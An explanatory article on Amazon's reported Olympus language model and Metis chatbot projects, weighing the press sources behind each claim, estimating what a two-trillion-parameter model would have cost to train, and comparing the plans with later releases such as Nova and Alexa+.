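# Amazon's Olympus and Metis projects: what was reported in 2023–2024 and what was released

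## What did the press report about Olympus, and on whose word?

Olympus and Metis were the codenames of two Amazon AI projects that journalists described in 2023 and 2024, mostly citing unnamed sources. Olympus was a large language model, and Metis was a consumer chatbot. Amazon never released a product under either name. In December 2024 it launched a family of models called Nova, and many observers think Olympus became Nova.

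A large language model is a program that learns from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which lets it answer questions, summarize documents or write code. Training improves its predictions by adjusting numbers inside the model called parameters, and the number of parameters is a rough measure of the model's size. Developers measure the training text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Models had grown very fast before Olympus made the news. In April 2023 AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division) told customers that the largest model of 2019 had 330 million parameters and the largest current ones more than 500 billion.

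### Amazon before the reports

Amazon was the biggest seller of cloud computing when generative AI took off. Goldman (2024), in *Why Amazon’s multi-billion dollar AI alliance with Anthropic isn’t the game-changer*, put AWS at 31 percent of the world market in the last quarter of 2023, against 24 percent for Microsoft and 11 percent for Google. But Microsoft was the main backer of OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had set off the boom in late 2022, and had rights to the technology behind it. A year later, the Associated Press reported in *Amazon launches its answer to ChatGPT* (2023) that Amazon still had no reputation as a leader in AI research. The same story cited a Stanford University index of ten leading models that ranked Amazon last for transparency, and disclosing so little left outsiders dependent on leaks.

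Amazon first responded in April 2023 with Bedrock, a service that sold access to models from the startups Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Stability AI alongside Titan, Amazon's first family of in-house models. Fortune (2023) quoted Adam Selipsky, then the head of AWS, as saying it was "unlikely that any one model is going to serve all customers". Amazon had reportedly held Titan back in 2022 because of technical problems and because executives thought ChatGPT was far superior, according to Business Insider's *Amazon is reportedly racing to build an AI model called Olympus* (2023).

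On September 25, 2023, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in return for a minority stake. Anthropic made AWS its primary cloud provider and agreed to train future models on Amazon's chips and offer them through Bedrock. The deal gave Amazon a strong model to sell, but Amazon didn't own the model or have exclusive access to it, since Google was also an Anthropic partner.

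By then Amazon had already reorganized its own research. In an email that leaked in August 2023, chief executive Andy Jassy told staff that Rohit Prasad, until then the head of the Alexa voice assistant, would lead a central team and report directly to Jassy. He wrote that the company had built several language models in different places and would now "pool some resources centrally to build our most ambitious LLMs". Voicebot, a site covering voice assistants, printed the passage in *Amazon Puts Alexa Leader Rohit Prasad in Charge of Generative AI Program* (2023). The team became Amazon AGI (artificial general intelligence). Theo Wayt of The Information, a subscription news site on the technology business, later reported that Prasad took about 8,000 of his 10,000 Alexa staff with him, citing one former senior Alexa employee.

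Although the email does not name Olympus, it is better evidence than most of what followed because its author is known and it shows that Amazon had decided to build a very large model three months before the codename surfaced. Amazon has since confirmed that the organization exists. In December 2025 it published a message in which Jassy referred to "the team we've called 'AGI'" and announced that Prasad would leave and Peter DeSantis would take over the group.

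### Two reports in two days

On November 7, 2023, The Information reported that Amazon was developing a model codenamed Olympus for its online store, Alexa and AWS customers, and could announce it as soon as December. Later coverage leaves unclear how many sources the site had. Rama, in *Amazon Committing Millions to Develop 'Olympus' LLM*, referred to the site's "source", in the singular, while ITPro's *Amazon Olympus could be the LLM to rival OpenAI and Google* referred to "sources at the company".

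On November 8, Reuters reported that Olympus "has 2 trillion parameters". Hu (2023), in *Amazon dedicates team to train ambitious AI model codenamed 'Olympus'*, attributed the figure to two people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because the details were not yet public. Other reports had given one trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4, so Hu concluded that Olympus could be among the largest models in training. (Later reporting gave a smaller size, as discussed in the next section.) Hu also reported that Prasad had brought researchers from Alexa AI and Amazon's science organization onto the team and given them dedicated resources. Amazon declined to comment, as it did when Business Insider asked.

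Hu's sources gave the size in the present tense, as that of a model that existed or was being built. They were vaguer about money, saying that Amazon was spending "millions", which could mean almost any amount. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon reportedly building ‘Olympus’ language model with 2 trillion parameters* (2023) pointed out that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. The sources also said there was no specific schedule for a release. That should have made readers cautious about a December announcement, though it doesn't flatly contradict one, since companies often announce models before customers can use them.

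The two reports support each other fairly well on the project's existence, since Reuters had its own sources, though it credited the codename to The Information. They do not confirm each other on the parameter count, which comes only from Hu's two sources. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the same employees spoke to both newsrooms.

Both outlets also explained why Amazon would want such a model when it had just agreed to put billions into Anthropic. Hu's sources said Amazon believed homegrown models would make AWS more attractive to business customers, who want access to the best models available. Anissa Gardizy, writing in The Information the day after the scoop, argued that after Titan's "rough start", Olympus was a sign that Amazon did not want to rely on others for key technology, least of all on a startup that stayed close to Google. She presented this as her own reading. Within days,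 PYMNTS's *Amazon Is Building an LLM Twice the Size of OpenAI’s GPT-4* credited unnamed "observers" with the idea that Amazon wanted to "control its own destiny", which was Gardizy's phrase.

Amazon publicly emphasized choice among many models, and ITPro asked where a single model meant to beat all the others would fit. But a company that sells access to other developers' models can still want its own, especially if its most popular supplier also sells through a competitor.

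### How the story changed in the retelling

Dozens of sites could repeat the two reports without adding a new source, and some changed what the reports said. In the mildest change, ITPro wrote that Olympus "could be rolled out as early as December", a claim about a finished product, where The Information had written only that Amazon could announce it in December. RetailWire's headline, *Amazon Unveils Ambitious AI Endeavor With Project Olympus*, presented a leak as a company announcement, though Amazon had unveiled nothing and was declining to comment.

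The size figure was distorted more. According to Tech.co's *How Will Amazon’s New AI Model ‘Olympus’ Compare to ChatGPT?*, Olympus would be "trained on 2 trillion parameters of data". Parameters are the numbers that training sets inside the model, not the data it is trained on, and a developer could train a model with two trillion of them on much more text or much less. The phrase therefore turns a statement about the model's size into one about the amount of its training data.

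BTW Media's *Amazon’s Olympus AI model to have twice the power of ChatGPT* made the strongest claims. It reported that Amazon "has launched" Olympus and had itself declared the model's size, which it gave as 20 trillion parameters against 10 trillion for GPT-4. Both numbers are ten times those in the Reuters report, though the two-to-one ratio is the same. The headline presents that ratio as "twice the power", although parameter count is a poor guide to ability. Yet the article later states that Amazon has kept silent about the project and that the release date is unknown.

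Some retellings were careful. SiliconANGLE kept the word "reportedly" in its headline and marked its inferences, for instance that an AWS motive suggested an AWS release. But none of the retellings, careful or not, adds evidence for the original claims, because all the November coverage relied on The Information's source or sources and the two people who spoke to Reuters.

### December 2023: a chatbot called Q

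The first event to watch for Olympus was re:Invent, the AWS conference held from November 27 to December 1, 2023. Amazon instead presented Amazon Q, a workplace chatbot, as its rival to ChatGPT. Amazon (2023) described Q as an assistant that employees could connect to their company's documents, code and software to answer questions, draft emails or carry out tasks. Most of Q was available only in preview.

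In its Bedrock announcement, Amazon (2023) also listed new models: Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and two of its own under the Titan name, an image generator and a model for searching pictures and text together. Olympus was not among them. Amazon also repeated that "No single model is ideal for every use case."

Q did little to settle doubts about Amazon's position. Gardizy reported in The Information that Amazon hoped the product would change the public's view that it was behind in AI, and that it would cost $10 less per person per month than Microsoft's assistant. Some early testers told her that Q had given wrong answers and had produced what looked like confidential information about AWS. An AWS spokesperson denied any leak of confidential information and said work on the product was continuing. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later told Goldman that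 the conference had been "underwhelming". Google also fell short of expectations that winter, and Gardizy's column opened with the news that it had delayed the launch of Gemini, its answer to GPT-4.

### The Verge, March 2024

The next substantial report came on March 29, 2024, in the week when Amazon paid the remaining $2.75 billion of its investment in Anthropic. In *Amazon scrambles for its place in the AI race*, a newsletter for the technology site The Verge, Heath wrote that Amazon's AGI team regarded Anthropic as a competitor. He reported that Olympus was in training and that the team had what he called an aggressive goal of outperforming Anthropic's latest Claude models, the newly released Claude 3, by the middle of the year.

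Heath did not say how many sources he had, and he supported most of the piece only with "I've learned" and "I'm told". The only person he quoted about the project was an "Amazon insider", who said Claude was "a clear winner for now" among teams that used language models without training them. He wrote of "whispers" that product teams, including parts of AWS, were switching to Claude while they waited, but he also reported that Amazon had no plan to move Rufus, its shopping assistant, from its in-house model to Claude.

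The Decoder's *Amazon's AI team faces pressure to outperform Anthropic's Claude models by mid-year* is otherwise faithful to Heath's report, but it attributes to the insider the judgment that Anthropic's models were far better than anything Amazon had made. Heath included that judgment without saying whose it was.

Heath was firm about the training and the mid-year goal, though a goal is evidence only of what a team intended. He was equally firm that Amazon would release Olympus "later this year", integrate it into nearly every part of the company and offer it to other businesses through AWS, but he cited no source in that sentence. He left open whether the model would beat Claude.

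Amazon responded this time. Spokesperson Matt Lambert told Heath that there would be "no single model that works best for every use case" and that the company's goal was to offer customers and internal teams a choice of models, "both Amazon-built" and from others. He neither confirmed nor denied Olympus. His statement is close to what Selipsky had said eleven months earlier and almost word for word what Amazon had published at re:Invent, so it reads as the company's usual answer. But he did acknowledge that Amazon's own teams were free to use other companies' models, which makes the talk of switching to Claude easier to believe.

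### The middle of 2024

By mid-2024, Amazon was not selling Olympus and had published no results that would let outsiders judge whether the team had caught up with Claude. In June, Fortune (2024) reported that former employees described Amazon as desperately behind Google, Microsoft and Meta. Research scientists who had worked on the language model for a new version of Alexa said that Amazon lacked the data and specialized chips to compete with OpenAI. They were describing the Alexa model, not Olympus, and former employees may judge a company harshly. Still, a shortage of chips and data would have been a problem for any large model at Amazon, though the former employees also said that the company had repeatedly prioritized generative AI for AWS over Alexa.

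Amazon had promised none of these dates. The Information had heard that December 2023 was possible, and Heath had heard that mid-2024 was an internal performance target, with the release to follow sometime that year. A missed date of this kind may mean that the project slipped, that the source was guessing, or that Amazon changed its plans after the source spoke, and the public record doesn't show which.

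Olympus was still unreleased on November 28, 2024, when SiliconANGLE (2024) relayed a new report by The Information that Amazon might present it at re:Invent the following week. The site was no longer sure whether this was the model Reuters had described a year before, a new version of it, or a different system. Days later Amazon launched Nova, after what Goldman (2024) called "nearly two years of speculation" about whether the company would produce competitive models.

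## Was there ever a two-trillion-parameter model?

Amazon probably planned a model with two trillion parameters, but no published account shows that it trained one. Only the two people who spoke to Hu in November 2023 described such a model in the present tense. Over the following year, three other publications reported sizes, two of them much smaller.

### Four accounts of the size

According to The Decoder, Heath's March 2024 report put the size of Olympus at "hundreds of billions of parameters". *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, June 12, 2024) quoted a former research scientist who worked on the Alexa language model. He called Project Olympus "a joke" and said the largest model in progress had 470 billion parameters.

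The last account came on November 27, 2024, when The Information reported that Amazon had developed a model for images and video. It cited one person with direct knowledge and two people who had spoken with Amazon about its plans. The Decoder's *Amazon develops video-focused AI system "Olympus" to compete with rivals* adds that, according to the same report, Prasad had laid out plans in late 2023 for four large text models, including one with 400 billion parameters and one with two trillion.

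| Account | Size | What the figure describes | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, November 8, 2023 | 2 trillion | Olympus, in the present tense | Two people familiar with the project |
| Heath, March 29, 2024, as retold by The Decoder | Hundreds of billions | Olympus, in training | Not stated |
| Goldman, June 12, 2024 | 470 billion | The largest model in progress | One former Alexa research scientist |
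| The Information, November 27, 2024, as retold by The Decoder | 400 billion and 2 trillion | Two of four text models planned in late 2023 | Unnamed sources |

The scientist's phrase "a joke" could mean that Olympus did not exist, that it existed but was going badly, or that the two-trillion figure was absurd. His own number is clearer, and it contradicts the idea that Amazon was training a two-trillion-parameter model in the months before he left. But he worked on the Alexa model and may not have known about everything else in the company.

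### How the accounts could fit together

The simplest explanation is that Hu's sources were describing a plan. Prasad set out his four models at about the time Reuters published its story, and an employee who had heard the plan could easily have said that Olympus "has" two trillion parameters. The 400-billion-parameter model in the same plan would fit Heath's "hundreds of billions" and is close to the scientist's 470 billion. Those last two figures may differ because the design changed, because a source rounded, or because they describe different models.

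This explanation relies heavily on The Decoder's summary of a single report, which first mentions "plans" for the four models and then describes the two largest as "in development". Amazon may instead have started the largest model and dropped it, which would also leave the 470-billion-parameter model as the largest in progress by 2024.

Olympus may also have been the name of a family of models. Hu's sources would then have given the size of the largest model and Heath's the size of a smaller one. Amazon was certainly working on more than one language model, since its spokesperson told Goldman that it was wrong to say the company used the same one for Alexa and Amazon Q. By late 2024, the name Olympus was also being used for a system that processed video, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon reportedly develops new multimodal language model* (2024). This explanation is compatible with the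 first, and together they account for all four reports.

A third possibility is that Olympus was a mixture-of-experts model. Some layers of such a model consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a mixture-of-experts model needs, while the number of active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token, determines how much arithmetic it does. If Olympus had two trillion parameters in total and a few hundred billion active ones, Hu and Heath could both have been right about the same model.

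Models of about that size already existed. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) reports that Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, had 1.6 trillion parameters. But none of the four accounts describes Olympus as a mixture of experts, and Prasad planned the 400-billion and two-trillion-parameter models as separate models. *Amazon Nova (formerly Olympus)* (Thompson, 2024) treats a dense model with 470 billion parameters as roughly equivalent to a two-trillion-parameter mixture of experts, but this is a rule of thumb about ability, not evidence that Amazon built either.

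### Twice the size of GPT-4?

Many of the November 2023 stories said that Olympus would be double the size of GPT-4. OpenAI has never confirmed the parameter count behind that comparison. It withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety. A few days later, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) stated that GPT-4 had one trillion parameters. Semafor spoke to eight people for the article but did not attribute the figure to any of them, and OpenAI declined to comment. Data Phoenix, covering the Reuters story, noted that the unconfirmed estimate had "taken off" since then.

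Other estimates of GPT-4's size were higher. On the day of the Reuters report, SiliconANGLE wrote that GPT-4 was thought to have about as many parameters as Olympus. Two months later James Hamilton, a senior vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon, put GPT-4 at 1.76 trillion parameters in his slides *Constraint-Driven Innovation* (2024), but gave no source. At a 2024 conference run by AI Engineer, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and used almost 600 billion operations per token. If Hamilton or Patel was right, a two-trillion-parameter Olympus would have been only 11 to 14 percent larger than GPT-4.

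Patel's second number suggests that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so 600 billion operations would mean about 300 billion active parameters, a sixth of the total. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed design. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* used OpenAI's published performance curves to estimate about 17 trillion parameters with the scaling rule for dense models, and about 1.1 trillion with the rule for mixtures of experts.

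### Amazon's data and chips

The former employees who told Goldman that Amazon was short of data and chips also said that the language model in the new Alexa had 100 billion parameters. Amazon had shown the model to reporters in September 2023, and by the following June had trained it further without making it bigger. The former employees said Amazon had used 3 trillion tokens to train it. Meta had trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

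Amazon was also short of data for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that uses selected examples of good answers. Meta had used 10 million examples for Llama 3. The former research scientist said Amazon's AGI organization had collected about one million, only half of them high-quality, and he blamed slow in-house annotators. He added that most of the team's chips were still Nvidia A100s. The newer H100 can do about three times as many operations per second.

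Amazon's spokesperson called the scientists' details "dated" and said they did not reflect the current state of the Alexa model, but Goldman pointed out that many of her sources had left within the previous six months. The spokesperson also said Amazon had access to hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the graphics chips on which most AI models train) and other AI chips. She disputed several claims about the Alexa project, but the article gives no alternative figure from her for the largest model.

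Her statement about chips and the scientist's could both be true. Amazon could own hundreds of thousands of chips, rent many of them to cloud customers, and still give the Alexa team too few of the best ones. Her total also included chips other than GPUs. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) wrote in the newsletter SemiAnalysis that machines using Amazon's own earlier chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia2, had not been competitive for training or running frontier models.

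Hamilton, a named source, provides better evidence. One of his slides, dated January 15, 2024, describes a training run "from earlier this year" for a dense model of 200 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. The run used 13,760 A100s, took 48 days, including time lost to faults, and cost about $65 million. It must have taken place in 2023, since 48 days don't fit into the first half of January. Hamilton labeled the run "1 gen old", which implies that something newer had followed.

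The slide lists no owner for the model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic whose newsletter Thompson quotes, understood it to be Amazon's, and Thompson identifies it as a Titan model. That is plausible, since NVIDIA says AWS scientists trained some of the largest Titan models on NVIDIA GPUs, over an AWS network that can link more than 10,000 of them. But AWS also rents such machines to other developers, so the training run is firm evidence only of what Amazon's data centers could do in 2023.

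### What the training would have taken

These figures can be used to estimate how hard a two-trillion-parameter model would have been to train. The calculations below are illustrations, because nobody has published Olympus's design or how much text Amazon planned to train it on.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). In its guidelines for AI developers, the European Commission (2025) gives an approximation for dense language models:

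training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula multiplies by six because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. The formula gives 6 × 200 billion × 4 trillion, or 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, for Hamilton's run. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second (312 teraFLOP/s), so the run achieved about 27 percent of what 13,760 of them could in theory have done in 48 days.

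The token count for Olympus is a guess. In *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, Lockwood (2024) applies a published rule that a model can keep learning from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Hamilton's run used exactly 20. At that ratio, a two-trillion-parameter model needs 40 trillion tokens, more than 13 times what the Alexa model had and well over twice what Meta used for Llama 3.

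A dense model of that size would then need 6 × 2 trillion parameters × 40 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. On 10,000 A100s running at 40 percent of their peak, a higher rate than Hamilton's run reached, training would take about 12 years. The total compute is 100 times that of Hamilton's run, so at the same cost per operation, training would cost about $6.5 billion. Hamilton expected training runs to cost more than $1 billion soon.

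A mixture of experts would need much less compute, because only its active parameters count in the formula. A two-trillion-parameter model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The same 10,000 chips could finish in about eight weeks if they ran as efficiently as they do for a dense model. In practice they might run less efficiently, since a mixture of experts has to move data between chips to reach the right expert.

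| Illustrative model | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 A100s at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 200 billion parameters (as in Hamilton's run) | 4 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | About 6 weeks |
| Dense, 470 billion | 9.4 trillion | 2.7 × 10^25 | About 8 months |
| Dense, 2 trillion, on as much text as the Alexa model | 3 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | About 11 months |
| Dense, 2 trillion | 40 trillion | 4.8 × 10^26 | About 12 years |
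| Mixture of experts, 2 trillion in total, 100 billion active | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | About 8 weeks |

Amazon could have shortened the 12 years with more or better chips. Training would have taken nearly four years on 10,000 H100s or about 15 months on 100,000 A100s, but no report describes Amazon giving its own model that many A100s in 2023. Amazon could also have trained a dense model on far less text, as in the third row, but that would have been a poor use of the money because the model would have been trained on only 1.5 tokens per parameter.

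Hu's sources were very probably wrong if they meant a dense model that Amazon was properly training at the time, but Amazon had enough hardware to train a mixture of experts of that size. The calculation can't show which kind they meant, and Amazon could have been planning a dense model for chips it did not yet have.

### What the size meant for regulation

At the time, governments were starting to use training compute to decide which models deserved special attention. On October 30, 2023, nine days before the Reuters report, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers of powerful models that could threaten national security (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary set other conditions, the requirement would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

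The duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models, so a plan could be enough to create it. Companies had to report planned training as well as training under way, how they protected the model from theft, and what safety testing had found. If Prasad's plan included a dense two-trillion-parameter model trained on 40 trillion tokens, Amazon might have had to tell the government about it even though it never built one. A separate rule covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 320,000 A100s at the peak rate used above. Hamilton's cluster had about 4 percent of that capacity.

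The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed under the AI Act to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to pose a systemic risk. Developers can contest that presumption. The comparison with Olympus is hypothetical, since the obligations took effect only in August 2025 and Amazon never put a model of that name on the market.

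The dense model with 40 trillion tokens would have passed both lines and the mixture of experts neither, so parameter count alone did not show whether Olympus was of regulatory interest. A dense 470-billion-parameter model trained at 20 tokens per parameter would pass the European line, while the mixture of experts, with four times as many parameters in total, would stay under it. The amount of training text matters just as much. The mixture of experts would cross the European line at about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3. The dense two-trillion-parameter model would stay below the American line if trained on fewer than about 8 trillion tokens.

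Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, released in 2026, shows the same effect with published numbers. It has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active, and was trained on 25 trillion tokens, according to *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*. Using the active parameters, the formula gives about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold. A dense model of the same total size, trained on the same text, would need ten times as much compute, which would put it above the threshold.

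Under European law, the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than the compute threshold. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* lists the number of parameters and the size of the dataset among the criteria. The Commission called training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" when explaining the much lower threshold it uses to identify general-purpose models, as quoted in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

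The American threshold ended when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he signed an order in June 2026 that set up voluntary channels between the government and frontier developers but imposed no new mandatory rules. The European threshold remains. Under the guidelines, the European Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to fine developers who break the rules up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

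## What was Metis, and what did Amazon release instead?

Metis was a chatbot that Amazon planned to compete with ChatGPT, and anyone would be able to use it in a web browser. Business Insider revealed the project on June 24, 2024, citing an internal document and unnamed people who knew about it. Other outlets relied on that article.

### What Business Insider reported

Thompson reproduces the article's central passage. According to the internal document, Metis would answer with text and images in a "smart, conversational manner", link to its sources, suggest follow-up questions and generate images. Business Insider's sources said Metis ran on Olympus, which they called a more powerful version of Titan.

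The features are the best-supported part of the story, although a document of this kind records only what a team plans to build. The claims about progress came from individuals. The fullest retelling, iPhone in Canada's *Amazon Working on AI Chatbot to Rival ChatGPT* (2024), credits a single source with the news that Jassy had recently reviewed the project and that employees were already testing it. One source also said the launch was planned for September, around the time of Amazon's usual Alexa event. Amazon declined to comment when GeekWire asked.

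If employees were testing a chatbot that ran on Olympus, Amazon had at least one working Olympus model by June 2024. That would be evidence against reading the former Alexa scientist's phrase "a joke" as a claim that Olympus did not exist.

Prasad's Amazon AGI team was building both Metis and Olympus. Many Alexa employees had moved over to help, according to Techzine's *Project Metis is Amazon's belated answer to ChatGPT and Gemini*, and Metis shared some technology with "Remarkable Alexa", a planned paid version of the voice assistant. So by mid-2024, at least some of the same people had worked on both consumer projects, Metis and Remarkable Alexa.

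One of Business Insider's sources expected Metis to work but wondered whether it was "already too late", adding, "We're playing chase." Techzine thought this concern was premature because nothing suggested that users would stay with ChatGPT if a better product appeared. ITPro's *ChatGPT could be facing some serious competition* was less optimistic, noting that competitors had released stronger models since the Olympus leak and that Meta was giving Llama 3 away.

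### How Metis would have looked things up and carried out tasks

Business Insider reported that Metis would use two techniques to do more than an ordinary language model can. One was retrieval-augmented generation, which would let it give current stock prices, for example. A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so on its own it cannot supply this morning's price. For each question, retrieval software works out what information is needed and looks it up, for instance in a market data feed or a search index. It passes the results to the model along with the question, and the model writes its answer from that text.

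Retrieval also makes source links easy to provide, since the software can list the documents it fetched. But the answer can still be wrong if the lookup returns the wrong page or the model misinterprets the right one. ITPro went too far in suggesting that retrieval could end worries about hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

Two outlets that retold the story, iPhone in Canada and TechRadar (*Amazon is reportedly working on its own AI chatbot*, 2024), also wrote that ChatGPT could draw only on its training data. Techzine correctly noted that ChatGPT and Gemini could already search the web and summarize the results, which is a form of retrieval. It still expected Metis to handle new information much better, but gave no evidence.

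The other technique was to make Metis an agent, a system that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The Decoder's *Amazon's answer to ChatGPT is somehow not Alexa* lists turning on the lights, booking a flight and planning a vacation as examples from the report. An agent needs access to APIs (application programming interfaces), the commands one program uses to operate another. To switch on a lamp, the model has to recognize that the user wants light, choose the lighting command from a list its developers have supplied, and fill in the room and the setting. Ordinary software then sends the command and returns the result to the model. A former Alexa intern told Goldman that in the months after ChatGPT's launch, nobody had proved that a language model could do this from a remark like "I can't see, turn it all on".

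Booking a flight is harder because it takes a chain of such commands. The agent has to search for flights, compare them, get the user's approval, enter the passenger's details and pay, and each step depends on the one before. If each step worked 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the booking would succeed only about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). A mistake in a booking is also more serious than turning on a lamp in the wrong room.

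Former Alexa employees doubted that the models of the time could handle even the simpler tasks. One who had worked on smart homes told Goldman that OpenAI's and Google's newest models still struggled to turn spoken dialogue into an API call. Another said language models were "not consistent enough" to connect to many different devices.

### The new Alexa runs late

By the end of September 2024, Amazon had released neither Metis nor a new Alexa. Journalists never learned why Metis wasn't released, but they documented Alexa's problems in detail. Because the two projects shared technology, some of those problems may also have affected Metis.

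Dave Limp, then Amazon's head of devices, demonstrated the new Alexa in September 2023, and the company promised a free preview soon. Day and Gurman (2025) reported in *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant* that the internal target for a test version was early 2024. But a former employee told Goldman that the software "didn't meet the go/no-go criteria" for release. Like other language models, it could hallucinate or produce toxic content, which made a wide release risky.

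The older Alexa made the job harder. It combined small machine learning models with thousands of handwritten rules, and it fetched prepared replies instead of composing new ones. That made it stilted in conversation but dependable for timers and lights. One former manager came to believe Amazon would have to run the old and new systems side by side for a while, but his superiors wanted to "burn the bridge" with the old one. Day and Gurman found that in some internal tests, devices stopped working after the attempted switch.

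By October 2024, Bloomberg was reporting that the new Alexa's launch had slipped into 2025. According to Engadget's *Amazon reportedly bumped back its AI-powered Alexa to next year* (2024), Amazon had cut off access to the test version and showed new Kindles on October 17, the date it had planned for the Alexa unveiling. The new Alexa was more likely than the old one to fail at basic tasks such as setting a timer.

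The best evidence came a few weeks later, when Del Rey (2024), in *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot*, described more than a dozen pages of internal Amazon documents written between August and early November. Employees called latency, the wait between a request and a response, "a critical issue". Testers gave the assistant an average satisfaction score of 4.57 out of 7, against a target of 5.5. It would launch with just over 300 Skills, Alexa's equivalent of apps, compared with about 100,000 on the existing version. The documents mentioned at least three target dates in 2024 for announcing the product, the last of them November 14, and Amazon missed them all.

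A spokesperson told Del Rey that some of the plans in the documents did not match what Amazon would eventually launch. She also said that getting a language model to carry out requests reliably was much harder than getting it to converse. The same difficulty applied to Metis.

Amazon unveiled the new assistant, now called Alexa+, on February 26, 2025. At the time, VICE, citing The Washington Post, reported that the release might be delayed again because the software had given wrong answers to test questions.

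### What consumers got

Amazon has released three consumer services that overlap with the plan for Metis.

Rufus, a shopping assistant in Amazon's app and website, came out in February 2024, four months before the Metis report, and had a much narrower purpose, so it cannot be Metis under another name. Despite what Heath had heard that March, Amazon later added Claude to Rufus, and it lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's Nova and a custom model among the models behind it. On May 13, 2026, Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which combines it with Alexa+. Customers can now type questions into the main search bar, whereas Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) notes that they had to click an icon to use Rufus. The new assistant can also buy an item when its price falls to a set level, or complete some purchases from other stores.

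The Nova website, nova.amazon.com, looks more like the Metis that Business Insider described. PPC Land (2025) dates its launch to March 31, 2025. Visitors can try Amazon's models in a browser, including one that generates images. The site came from Prasad's organization, which had reportedly been building Metis. But Prasad said it was for "every developer and tech enthusiast", and Constellation Research's *AWS, Amazon court developers to take Nova models for a spin* described visitors choosing among models by name. The site was more a showcase for Amazon's models than a ChatGPT competitor for the general public. Amazon also announced Nova Act, a separate model for tasks in a web browser, and offered developers an early version of the tools for using it.

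Alexa+ is the Amazon release most similar to Metis in function. Amazon (2025) priced it at $19.99 a month, or free with a Prime membership. Early access had opened by about the time the Nova website launched. Amazon promised a browser version when it unveiled Alexa+, but didn't release it until January 5, 2026, and at first only to early-access users, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Comes After Siri With Alexa+ Web and Mobile Browser* (2026). By July 2026, Alexa+ was open to everyone in the United States and Canada and in early access in eight other countries.

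Both techniques planned for Metis are central to Alexa+. Amazon said at the launch that Alexa+ grounds its answers in outside information, including news from more than 200 outlets, and can string several API calls together, for example to book a restaurant table and then text the plan to a friend. Where a company offers no suitable API, Alexa+ is meant to use the company's website as a person would. To keep responses fast, a routing system sends each request to the best suited of several models, including Nova and Claude.

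Amazon has not published how many requests go to each. Its open use of Claude settles part of an earlier dispute. In June 2024, former employees told Goldman that privacy concerns kept the Alexa team from using Claude. The spokesperson denied this but would not show how the new Alexa used the model. By August 2024 there were reports that Claude would power the new Alexa, and Amazon confirmed Claude's role six months later.

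| | Metis, as reported | Rufus, later Alexa for Shopping | Nova website | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Tentatively September 2024; never appeared | February 2024; replaced in May 2026 | March 2025 | Early access in 2025; browser version from January 2026 |
| Main use | General chatbot | Shopping | Trying Amazon's models | General assistant |
| Models | Olympus | Claude Sonnet, Nova and a custom model (Rufus) | Nova | Several, including Nova and Claude |
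| Image generation | Planned | Not among the features announced in May 2026 | Yes | Not in Amazon's announcement |
| Tasks | Lights, flights, vacation plans | Filling carts, buying products | Nova Act, offered separately to developers | Lights, restaurant tables, groceries, home repairs |

### Did Metis become Alexa+?

Amazon has never said what happened to Metis, and there appears to be no published report that the company canceled it, renamed it or merged it into another product. Thompson lists both Metis and Olympus as internal names for Nova, but he cites no source, and Nova is a family of models, while Metis was a chatbot.

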